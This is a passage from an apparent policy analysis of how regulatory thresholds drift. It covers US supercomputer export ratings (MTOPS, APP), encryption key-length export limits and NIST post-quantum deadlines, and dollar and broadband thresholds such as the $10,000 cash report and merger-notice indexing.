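With reviews that frequent, the statutory wait began to delay changes to the notice level. A level of 12,500 took effect on 14 August 2000, and 16 days later Clinton reported to Congress that it should be 28,000. Exporters had to keep giving notice above the old level until 26 February 2001, even though the rule in the Federal Register described 28,000 as the "realistic and enforceable" level. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

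### Where a threshold can be defended

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on fast computers rest on three premises: some important military work needs such computers, some hostile countries could do that work, and governments can keep the computers from those countries. By their test, a threshold is defensible only if it lies in a range where all three premises hold.

The bottom of the range is the performance that governments cannot control. It is the speed of the fastest computer that hostile countries already have or can easily get. A computer is hard to control if it is small, mass-produced and sold through many dealers, or easy to upgrade. A threshold below this level burdens exporters without stopping determined buyers.

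The top of the range is the minimum performance needed for important military work. A threshold above this level would leave some computers capable of that work uncontrolled. To find the level, the researchers asked specialists for the least powerful computer they could manage with, which was often much slower than the one they used. The performance needed for a given task tends to fall as programmers find better methods.

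In mid-1995 the researchers put the bottom of the range, the uncontrollable level, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000, and a group of operational tasks, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 was therefore defensible, but the researchers expected the uncontrollable level to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, above the starting points of both groups. They recommended reviewing the threshold at least once a year.

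Measured against this range, the civilian threshold of 7,000 was about right in 1996. The military threshold of 2,000 was too low from the start, yet Congress then wrote it into law as the notice level. There was still some case for a lower military threshold, since a company that knows it is selling to a weapons laboratory can be required to ask permission first. But buyers could get around it by hiding their purpose, as the one at Arzamas-16 did.

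Once computers that cannot be effectively controlled are fast enough for the military uses at issue, no performance threshold works well. A low threshold stops few of the intended buyers, while a high one leaves the military uses below it unrestricted. Goodman and colleagues wanted the government to list the tasks that still required controllable computers and remove each one when ordinary machines became good enough for it. If no tasks remained, there would be no reason to keep the controls. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded in 1998 that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

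Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the Stanford study had not shown the machines to be uncontrollable and had not examined what hostile countries would do with them. In testimony on related work, GAO added that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that US manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign rivals.

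These findings weaken the commercial case for raising the threshold more than they weaken the Stanford argument, which was also about machines leaking out through American companies' dealers. The Russian case gives some support to each side, because the laboratory got its computers, but the United States found out and, after two years of negotiation, had them moved to a civilian centre.

### How clusters broke the metric

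The MTOPS rating applied to one computer at a time. Under the 1994 rules, exporters did not add together the ratings of machines connected by a local network. This made sense when networks were mostly used to share files and printers, but during the 1990s engineers learned to make many cheap computers work together on one problem.

Suppose a buyer acquires 64 machines rated at 1,900 MTOPS each. In 1998 none of them would have required notice or a licence. If a manufacturer had built the same 64 processors into one parallel computer with fast internal links, the formula would have given a coefficient of 0.75 to numbers 2 to 32 and 0.60 to numbers 33 to 64. Treating each processor as a single element, the total would be

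1,900 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60) ≈ 82,600 MTOPS

or more than 40 times the notice level. A home-made cluster with slower links would do less useful work than that, but its official rating would still be 1,900.

Government agencies disagreed about how well clusters could substitute for single fast computers. In 2002 the State Department maintained that clusters had made fast computers uncontrollable, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. GAO agreed with Defense, noting that a custom-built cluster could be harder to run than to build, because users had to do by hand what a manufacturer's software would do automatically.

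In 2001 the State Department probably overestimated how strongly clusters supported raising the threshold, but the argument soon became stronger. By 2006 Chinese clusters of ordinary processors were on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers.

### What the higher numbers gave up

The 1997 law required each presidential justification to address whether computers at the new level were available abroad, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found fault with these justifications. Its most detailed criticism, in *Export Controls* (2002), concerned the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

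The administration had told Congress that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, rated at nearly 190,000, by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten that spring and found that only Unisys was making them. Several others planned to wait until 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make them. Officials had taken the forecast from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Commerce did not do its own study of foreign availability because, according to senior officials, it lacked the resources. As a result, the threshold was ahead of the market by 2002, after being years behind it in 1999.

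GAO learned that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. The officials responsible said they had based the 190,000 MTOPS figure on the market and their view of what they could control, not on military applications. The 98 percent figure gives little indication of which needs matter most, but a 2001 study by the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had found that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. The civilian licence threshold had already risen above that figure in 1999.

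The administration argued that nobody could do what the law required. Defense officials doubted that they could ever list every military use, and the 1999 review had found "no definitive line" between levels of computing power that mattered to security and levels that didn't. If that is right, the range that Goodman and colleagues described has no clear upper limit, and a threshold can only follow the market. GAO replied that officials who have not studied the uses cannot know how much raising the threshold would harm security.

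The disagreement matters much more for computers that are not yet on sale than for those already sold everywhere, because a licence requirement cannot keep the latter from buyers, however capable they are. GAO's most serious finding is therefore that the forecast about Itanium servers was wrong.

Even so, the licences of that period gave little protection. In 2001 companies applied for 16 licences to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the Commerce Department approved 15, including six for China. A licence could restrict where the computer was kept and how it was used, but only inspections could show whether the buyer complied, and more than 700 checks in China were outstanding in January 2002. The small number of applications also suggests that the old threshold was costing American manufacturers little.

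The increase also put US controls at odds with those of its partners. CoCom had dissolved in 1994, and in 1996 a looser group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began coordinating controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its other members kept their computer threshold at 28,000 when the United States moved to 190,000, and State Department officials worried that acting alone would make later agreements harder to reach. The group revised its list in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) brought the US list into line a year later.

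### A new metric in 2006

By then almost nobody defended MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues had warned in 1995 that a single speed rating missed things that many military systems depended on, such as communication between computers. In 2000, GAO recommended looking for new measures. But the 1997 law named MTOPS, and in 2002 Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO that only Congress could replace it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions.

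Finding a better metric was difficult in any case. Some proposals simply counted processors, while others added the speed of a computer's memory and internal connections. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), all of them were hard to define or required manufacturers to hand over more confidential data. The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), was simpler than MTOPS:

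APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + ... + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. Officials chose the weights after comparing the two kinds' performance on a range of real applications. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the new threshold was 0.75 WT. A vector supercomputer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a machine made of non-vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion.

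The change from MTOPS to APP altered how computers ranked against each other, as well as the scale. The Power Mac G4's multimedia unit works on short rows of 32-bit numbers, so it adds nothing to the APP. That leaves two 64-bit operations per cycle, or 0.0009 trillion a second, which gives 0.00027 WT after weighting. The G4 went from about one 70th of the MTOPS threshold in force before the change to about one 2,800th of the new APP threshold.

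Like MTOPS, APP left out computers connected by a local network, so it did not solve the problem of clusters, which the government accepted it could not control. The government set the threshold high enough to allow for the Chinese clusters on the Top500 list, and concentrated on vector machines and other specialised systems that few companies could make. This approach came closer to the Stanford test than the increases of 2001 and 2002 had, because the Defense and Energy departments started by asking which computers they used for sensitive work and which they could still control. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) nonetheless found that the report to Congress again fell short of what the law required.

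Once officials had a proposal, the revision went fairly quickly. The two departments did their assessment in 2004, the United States took the formula to the Wassenaar Arrangement in April 2005, and the members agreed to it that December. The president reported to Congress on 3 February 2006 and the rule took effect on 24 April. He used the 60-day procedure for changing the threshold's value to change the metric too, without waiting for a new statute. Counting from the Stanford warning, replacing the metric took more than a decade. During the rewrite, officials also found a 500 MTOPS limit, in a provision on processing licence applications, that they had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the other numbers.

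The APP threshold rose more slowly than its predecessor. The United States raised it to 8 WT in 2014 and 29 WT in 2018, following changes to the Wassenaar list. By then it had grown by a factor of 39 in twelve and a half years, doubling about every 28 months. APP ignored short numbers, which made sense for a rule about nuclear weapons simulation but became a weakness as developers came to train AI models mostly with 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The chip controls that the United States introduced in 2022 therefore needed a different rating.

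## Encryption key lengths, from DES to the post-quantum timetable

While US officials were raising the speed threshold for exported computers, they were also limiting the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. They set a ceiling on key length, the number of bits in the secret number used to encrypt a message. The government also sets a floor, the minimum strength of the encryption its own agencies use, and officials handled it very differently from the ceiling.

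### Key length and brute force

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. The simplest attack, brute force, is to try each value in turn until the message becomes readable, which takes half the possible values on average. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work, so one extra bit offsets a halving in the cost of computing. If that cost halves every 18 months, a key needs t/1.5 extra bits to be as expensive to break after t years.

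In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried 88 billion keys a second. The table shows how long it would have taken to try every key of a given length. The last column gives the year when the same money would buy a machine that finishes in a day, if costs halve every 18 months.

| Key length (bits) | Possible keys | Time to try them all, 1998 | Year a one-day search costs the same |
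|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds | 1979 |
| 56 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days | 2003 |
| 75 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 14,000 years | 2031 |
| 90 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 450 million years | 2054 |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years | 2111 |

Going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work of trying every key by 65,536 and adds 24 years of protection. Going from 56 to 128 bits adds another 108 years. The extra bits add very little work for the user. In the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher most of the world uses today, a 256-bit key takes about 40 percent more computation than a 128-bit key.

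These figures apply to symmetric encryption, in which sender and receiver share one key. Public-key systems let strangers agree on a shared key or check each other's signatures. They rely on mathematical problems such as factoring a very large number. Because there are much faster ways to factor than trying every possibility, the keys have to be longer. Engineers therefore compare systems by "security strength", the length of the symmetric key that would be equally hard to break. In slides for a March 2026 meeting, Regenscheid (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates both a 3,072-bit RSA key and a 256-bit key on the elliptic curve P-256 at 128 bits of security strength.

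### The export ceiling

In the early 1990s US law classed most encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to approve mass-market products quickly if their keys had no more than 40 bits. Banks could often get permission for longer keys, but most other buyers could not, so for them 40 bits was in effect the cap. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in the US and a 40-bit version abroad.

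The government wanted the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to be able to go on reading them. A good ceiling on key length would have been low enough for the NSA to break the keys and high enough to keep out thieves, but the range between the two is narrow. Suppose the agency can spend $300 million on machines and a thief $10,000. The agency can try 30,000 times as many keys in the same time, which lets it break keys only about 15 bits longer (log₂ 30,000). If attackers gain one bit every 18 months, a ceiling set at the agency's limit would come within the thief's reach after about 22 years. If the agency needs its answer within an hour but the thief can wait a year, the thief's extra time offsets 13 of the 15 bits, and the ceiling would come within the thief's reach in less than three years.

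Outsiders soon showed that 40 bits was too few. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key to a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's software. It took him eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, mostly idle machines at French research institutes.

| Year | Keys US companies could readily export | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
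| 1992 | 40 bits | – |
| 1995 | 40 bits | 40-bit key found in eight days |
| 1997 | 56 bits, with a promise of key recovery | 56-bit key found in about three months |
| 1998 | 56 bits, without that promise from the end of the year | 56-bit key found in 56 hours |
| 1999 | 56 bits | 56-bit key found in under 23 hours |
| 2000 | Any length, for most products and buyers | – |

In May 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended allowing free export of products with 56-bit keys and raising that limit periodically as technology improved. That October the Clinton administration announced that, from January 1997, a company could export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to develop "key recovery", which would give officials a way to obtain a user's key. The government did not adopt the periodic increases.

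The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys. In June 1997, less than six months after the new ceiling took effect, volunteers linking thousands of ordinary computers over the internet found a DES key in a public contest. Another network cut the record to 39 days early in 1998. That July, the EFF's machine found a key in 56 hours, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. That result was a little lucky, since the machine had tried only about a quarter of the keys. Six months later, the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers together tried 240 billion keys a second and found a key in nearly 23 hours, according to a release by the EFF (1999) that criticised federal policies for still favouring DES.

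The White House dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after a small non-profit group had shown it could break them. Each increase therefore came when the new level was already failing. In January 2000 the government stopped using key length as the dividing line and let companies export encryption of any strength to most private buyers after a single technical review. By then foreign firms were selling strong encryption, anyone could download it, and a federal appeals court panel had ruled that some of the controls on publishing encryption software violated the right to free speech.

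The ceiling may still have been useful to the NSA in the meantime, though nobody outside the agency can say how much foreign traffic it read because of 40-bit keys. The harm to users was easier to see, and Lotus found a way to reduce it. In 1996 the company gave the export version of its Notes software a 64-bit key but encrypted 24 of the bits so that the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to search only 40 bits, while a thief had to search all 64. This made the keys harder for others to break than for the NSA, which a single limit on key length could not do, but foreign customers had to accept that a US spy agency held part of their keys.

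### How the 1996 advice held up

In November 1995 seven cryptographers and computer scientists met for a day in Chicago to work out how long encryption keys should be. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had hired them, according to a 1996 notice from the engineers' association IEEE, *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security*. The alliance had an interest in the answer because its members wanted the ceiling on key lengths raised.

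Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, advised at least 75 bits for data that needed protection immediately, and at least 90 bits in new systems that had to protect it for the next 20 years. They worked from the attacker's budget, estimating that an intelligence agency with $300 million could find a 56-bit key in 12 seconds. A 75-bit key would take the same agency about ten weeks, which is how they arrived at the first minimum. For the second, they assumed that attackers would gain one bit every 18 months, or about 13 bits over 20 years. That brings the minimum to 88 bits, and 90 leaves a small margin.

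The group had estimated that a company department with $300,000 could find a 56-bit key in 19 days with off-the-shelf programmable chips, or in three hours with custom chips. The EFF soon built a machine with custom chips for slightly less, but it needed 9.5 days for a full search. The group was right that a modest budget was enough to break DES, though it overestimated how fast a first attempt would be.

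The 20-year advice held up well against brute force. Nobody has built a public machine to search for 90-bit keys, but the Bitcoin network offers a rough comparison. Its computers cannot search for encryption keys, but they also work by making repeated guesses at a mathematical puzzle. In early 2016 they made about 10^18 guesses a second. At that rate, trying every 75-bit key would take about ten hours, and trying every 90-bit key would take 39 years. By late 2025 the network was roughly a thousand times faster, which cuts the time for 90 bits to two weeks. The comparison suggests that 90 bits lasted about as long as the group said it would, and not much longer.

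Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, reached a similar slope by another route. They thought it almost impossible to identify an organisation's attackers and measure their power, so they looked for a margin that had been good enough in the past. They assumed that DES was secure enough for business until 1982, five years after its introduction, when its first review was due. They then let computing power per dollar double every 18 months and attackers' budgets double every ten years:

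bits needed in year y = 56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10)

The formula gives 67 bits for 1996 and 82 for 2016, each about eight fewer than Blaze and colleagues recommended, because businesses in 1982 were not trying to keep out an agency with $300 million. By the same formula, 1961 was the last year in which 40 bits would have been enough.

Key length is also only a proxy for security. Blaze and colleagues called their figures minimums because attackers often find cleverer methods than brute force. Attackers found flaws in RC4 itself, the cipher in Netscape's browser, and by 2015 the internet's standards body had banned it from secure web connections at every key length, including 128 bits.

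### What the ceiling left behind

In the 1990s, web security software let a browser and a server negotiate the strength of their encryption. To satisfy the export rules, programmers included deliberately weak options with 40-bit symmetric keys and 512-bit public keys. Hardly anyone needed these options after 2000, but many operators left them on so that old software would still work.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. Flaws in several common browsers let an attacker between a browser and a server force the connection to use a 512-bit export key, although the browser had never asked for one. Researchers could factor such a key in a few hours on about $100 worth of rented computers, and more than a quarter of secure web servers still accepted the weak option. Logjam, which followed in May, used the export version of another method for agreeing on keys and worked on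 about 8 percent of the million most popular secure sites. Many of those servers relied on the same published 512-bit number, so an attacker could do most of the calculation once and reuse it against all of them.

The limit had never applied to connections within the United States, but American users were also exposed, and the NSA's website was among those that accepted the weak keys. Repealing a limit does not remove it from products designed to comply with it, and software makers had to issue patches 15 years after this one stopped applying.

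Export controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement also still apply to encryption with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits. Taken literally, that covers almost every phone and web browser on sale. Governments have kept the threshold workable by exempting mass-market products and published software, and a broad US licence exception covers much of what is left. Some sales of specialised equipment to foreign governments still need a licence, but that depends on the type of product and the buyer, so raising the threshold to 80 bits would change almost nothing. The remaining burden is paperwork, because a company has to establish which exemption covers its product.

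### Minimum strengths with end dates

The US government first set a minimum key length through a standard, DES, which it was supposed to review every five years. It reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993. A few months before the 1993 decision, the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. But agencies and banks had bought a lot of DES equipment, and NIST had no replacement ready. It adopted AES, whose shortest key is 128 bits, in 2001 and withdrew DES only in 2005, seven years after the EFF's demonstration.

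In 2005 NIST changed its approach and gave each security strength an end date in its key-management guidance. Federal agencies could rely on 80 bits until the end of 2010 and on 112 bits until the end of 2030, after which they would need at least 128. For RSA, these strengths correspond to keys of about 1,024, 2,048 and 3,072 bits. Users of 112-bit systems therefore had 25 years' notice. A strength with an end date lapses unless officials decide to extend it, whereas a review date only requires them to look at the standard again, and the easiest choice is to reaffirm it.

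In January 2011 NIST extended the first deadline, allowing agencies to keep using 80-bit signatures and key agreement until the end of 2013 if they accepted the risk. The companies that issue website certificates, which confirm which key belongs to a site, adopted the same date for moving to 2,048-bit RSA. Browser makers removed the remaining 1,024-bit root keys over the next two years or so.

The delay did little visible harm, because NIST had left a margin. The largest RSA key that researchers had publicly factored by 2013 had 768 bits, well short of 1,024. Lenstra and Verheul's formula gives 2013 as the year when 80-bit security stops being adequate, so the original date was slightly cautious and the extended date was about right.

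Users did worse with SHA-1, a function that condenses a document into a short fingerprint for signing. It was supposed to offer 80 bits of strength, and NIST set the same deadline, the end of 2013, for ending its use in new signatures. The internet company Netcraft reported that NIST's own website got a new certificate signed with SHA-1 in January 2014. Most other sites were no quicker to switch. Chrome and Firefox began rejecting such certificates in January 2017, a month before researchers published the first pair of different documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. NIST's deadline gave website owners a reason to plan, but most of them switched when browser makers threatened to block their visitors.

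### The post-quantum timetable

Quantum computers complicate the floor because longer keys would barely slow their attacks on public-key systems. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method by which a large quantum computer could factor numbers and solve the related problem behind elliptic curves. Moving from the curve P-256 to the longer P-384 makes an attack with ordinary computers about 2^64 times harder, a factor of 18 billion billion. A quantum attack would need only about one and a half times as many error-corrected qubits (the units a quantum computer calculates with) and three to four times as many operations. The old metric, strength in bits against an ordinary computer, is therefore a poor measure of how safe a public-key system is from a quantum one.

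Symmetric keys are much less vulnerable to quantum computers, and Regenscheid confirms that NIST will continue to approve symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of strength. For public keys, NIST had to replace the method instead of requiring longer keys. In August 2024 it published three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that neither classical nor quantum computers are known to solve quickly.

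NIST then had to fit its old dates to the new methods. Keeping the 2030 deadline for 112-bit keys would have forced many organisations to move to 128-bit keys and then replace those a few years later. The November 2024 draft therefore "deprecated" 112-bit public keys after 2030, meaning that agencies could still use them at their own risk, and disallowed them only after 2035. Stronger public keys would stay fully acceptable until 2035, according to the copy of the draft's table in *NIST's Roadmap*. The final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, is stricter and deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

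| Public-key strength | Guidance from 2005 | Draft, November 2024 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | Not acceptable after 2030 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| 128 bits or more | Acceptable, no end date | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

The 2035 goal came from a 2022 presidential memorandum. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, had already moved the date forward for high-value and high-impact federal systems, excluding national security systems, which the NSA oversees. It directs agencies to use post-quantum methods for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. It also calls for a proposed rule that would hold contractors to the 2030 date.

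Keys come before signatures in the changeover because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists, but cannot forge signatures until then. If a message must stay secret for x years and the changeover takes y years, the last messages sent under the old system are safe only if a quantum computer is more than x + y years away. For records that must stay secret for ten years, a changeover that ends in 2030 is soon enough if no such computer exists before 2041, and one that ends in 2035 is soon enough if none exists before 2046.

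Estimates of when a quantum computer might be able to break public-key encryption have also moved. In 2019, researchers at Google estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits, and in May 2025 one of them, Craig Gidney, cut the estimate to under a million. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Microsoft and other companies warned such a machine could appear within about five years. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) is less definite, saying that most industry experts expect such a machine, possibly as soon as the 2030s, but that their estimates vary widely. Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft have set themselves a deadline of 2029, and the UK, Canada, Australia and Japan have set milestones for critical government systems between 2028 and 2030.

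It is doubtful that US agencies will meet the new dates. NIST wrote that they "leave little margin", and it estimates that the new methods could take 10 to 20 years to spread through technology in use, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Counted from the August 2024 standards, that means 2034 to 2044, so meeting even the 2035 date would require adoption at close to the fastest rate NIST estimates. None of the 24 agencies GAO examined had fully carried out three basic preparations, which included listing where they use encryption and estimating the cost of replacing it. GAO first issued these findings in a restricted report in September 2025, before the order, so agencies may have made progress since. The White House budget office required each of them to submit a migration plan by October 2026, as *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) reports.

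At the start of December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The agency also told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which means they need to look for P-256 too. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that readers took the statement to mean anything from "All cryptography is broken" to "Everything is fine". He points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not imply that it is unsafe.

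Google acted on P-256 almost at once, announcing on 3 December that its Chrome browser would stop trusting website certificates that depend on a certificate authority's P-256 key from 15 March 2027. NIST's 2024 draft would have left the curve fully acceptable until 2035, and its final report until 2030, but website operators now have about fifteen weeks. Other users of the curve cannot move that quickly. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found it in 16 of the 19 root keys behind the US system for verifying caller ID, all of them valid until 2035 or later. Before phone companies could issue stronger certificates, every carrier would have to upgrade its equipment to handle a second algorithm, because the only one that the call-signing standard requires everyone to support uses P-256. The managers of the internet's domain name system plan to create their first P-256 root key in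 April 2027, six weeks after Chrome's cut-off.

### Who pushed for each change

Software companies wanted the export limit on key length raised because they were losing foreign customers, and they could afford to hire cryptographers and lobby Congress. The NSA and the FBI wanted to keep it low. Foreign users, who bore most of the risk of weak keys, had little say in Washington. Because the companies and the agencies both treated the number as a bargaining position, the government was late each time it raised the limit, and it did so in a few large steps.

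No comparable lobby pushes to raise the minimum key length. Vendors lose nothing when the minimum becomes too low and may prefer to keep selling their old products, and users rarely notice. Without a deadline, pressure for change tends to come only after someone publicly breaks the cipher, as happened with DES. NIST's schedule creates that pressure earlier. Federal agencies have to buy encryption modules that meet NIST's standards, so a company that wants to sell to them in 2031 has a reason to start redesigning its products years before.

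The floor's better record is not all due to the dates, however, because the floor was also easier to get right. Longer keys require so little extra computing that NIST could set its minimum far above what attackers could break, and an error of several years would do little harm. The ceiling had to fall within a narrow range of key lengths that the NSA could break and others could not. NIST could also change its dates by publishing new guidance, and no intelligence agency needed the floor to stay low.

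Regular increases alone would not have made the 40-bit limit of 1992 adequate. If the government had raised it by one bit every 18 months, it would have reached 45 bits by 2000, which the EFF's machine could search in under seven minutes. The increases would have kept the cost of an attack about where it was in 1992, when 40 bits was already too few to keep out a determined company. A schedule preserves the margin of the number it starts from, which in NIST's case was large.

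## Money and broadband thresholds: indexing, yearly review and new statutes

A fixed dollar amount also goes out of date, though more slowly than a key length or a processor rating. US lawmakers have dealt with this in several ways, and four thresholds show how each has worked.

| Threshold | Early value | Value in 2026 | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transactions banks must report | $10,000 (1972) | $10,000 | Treasury regulation, no schedule |
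| Mergers companies must notify | $50 million (2000) | $133.9 million | Yearly formula |
| Broadband benchmark, download speed | 0.2 Mbps (1999) | 100 Mbps | Yearly review by a commission |
| Banks under stricter federal rules | $50 billion (2010) | $250 billion, with some rules from $100 billion | New statute |

### The $10,000 cash report

US banks must report cash transactions that exceed $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO (2024). At the time, $10,000 was more than a typical household earned in a year. More than four decades later, a typical family earned that much by March 17, the Bipartisan Policy Center calculated in *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*

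An equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been about $72,880. Prices therefore rose a little more than sevenfold in 51 years, or about 4 percent a year. At that rate a threshold takes 59 years to be off by a factor of ten, compared with two to seven years for the AI quantities discussed earlier. Because the drift was slow, the Treasury had plenty of time to act, but the problem was not urgent in any single year.

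Banks filed 20.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The yearly total has grown by about 62 percent since fiscal 2002. GAO estimated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014, leaving about two million reports at most in 2024. Law enforcement used only a small portion of the reports during the period GAO examined.

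The argument for keeping the low threshold is that a routine report can become useful years later, when the customer comes under investigation. Over two years, more than 87 percent of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch recommended for prosecution had a related bank filing. But that figure includes other filings, such as reports of suspicious transactions, so we can't tell from it how many cases depended on a report of an ordinary cash transaction between $10,000 and $73,000.

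People who want to adjust the threshold for inflation have to agree on a starting year. The American Bankers Association (2024), which lobbies for the banks that prepare the reports, dates the $10,000 figure to about 80 years ago and puts its current equivalent at nearly $170,000. The choice of index matters as much. If the 1972 figure had grown with the US economy instead of prices, it would have passed $200,000 by 2023.

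A bill introduced in October 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025) would raise the threshold to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation every five years. Because $30,000 is about $4,100 in 1972 money, the bill would set the threshold at well under half its original real value and keep it there. The Treasury could raise the threshold without Congress, because the figure is in its own regulation. Its financial crimes bureau has agreed with GAO that it should reduce the number of unused reports. But the government has had little reason to hurry, since banks bear most of the cost of preparing them.

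### Indexing merger notices

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and usually wait, before completing it. In 2000 Congress raised the minimum deal size from $15 million to $50 million and told the FTC to adjust the new figure every year from 2005 in line with gross national product, the total income of the country's residents and companies.

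The FTC announced the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million on 14 January, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) reports that it applied to deals closing on or after 17 February. The change needed no new decision and took effect in five weeks, compared with the 180-day wait that Congress once imposed on the computer threshold.

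The HSR filing threshold rose 5.93 percent from 2025 to 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026). The 22 adjustments since 2005 have averaged about 4.5 percent. The formula can also lower the threshold, as it did after the recessions of 2009 and 2020. Congress in effect chose to keep the threshold at a constant share of the economy. Because national product grows faster than prices, the threshold has risen well beyond the level that inflation alone would have produced, a little under $90 million.

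Indexing can't correct a starting value that was wrong. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that after the increase of 2000, antitrust enforcement almost stopped for the deals that no longer required notice, while mergers between competitors of that size became more common. The agencies could still challenge such a merger, but they first had to find out about it. If $50 million was too high, then $133.9 million is also too high, because it was calculated from the $50 million figure.

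Adjusting a threshold for growth in national product also doesn't make deal size a better proxy for harm to competition. Two clinics that treat most of the patients in one town may be worth far less than $133.9 million, while two much larger companies may have no customers in common. A start-up that could challenge the market leader may also be cheap when the leader buys it. Indexing works well for the narrow job of keeping a dollar figure at the same economic size, provided someone checks from time to time whether that size is still right.

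### The broadband benchmark

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to report regularly, now yearly, on whether advanced telecommunications are "being deployed to all Americans in a reasonable and timely fashion". If the FCC finds that they are not, it must act at once to speed up deployment. The law describes the service only in words such as "high-speed" and "high-quality", so the commissioners chose to set a minimum speed. They state it in megabits per second (Mbps), with download speed before upload speed.

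*Defining Broadband* (Kruger 2017) lists the speed and the finding in each report up to 2016. The table adds the later reports and the party that held the majority.

| Reports | Benchmark (Mbps) | Majority | Was deployment reasonable and timely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.2/0.2 | Democratic | Yes |
| 2000 | 0.2 in at least one direction | Democratic | Yes |
| 2002–2008 | 0.2 in at least one direction | Republican | Yes |
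| 2010–2012 | 4/1 | Democratic | No |
| 2015–2016 | 25/3 | Democratic | No |
| 2018–2021 | 25/3 | Republican | Yes |
| 2024 | 100/20 | Democratic | No |
| 2026 | 100/20 | Republican | Yes |

The download benchmark rose 500-fold in 25 years, doubling about every 2.8 years on average. Although reports were required every year, the benchmark was raised only three times, after gaps of eleven and a half years, four and a half years and just over nine years.

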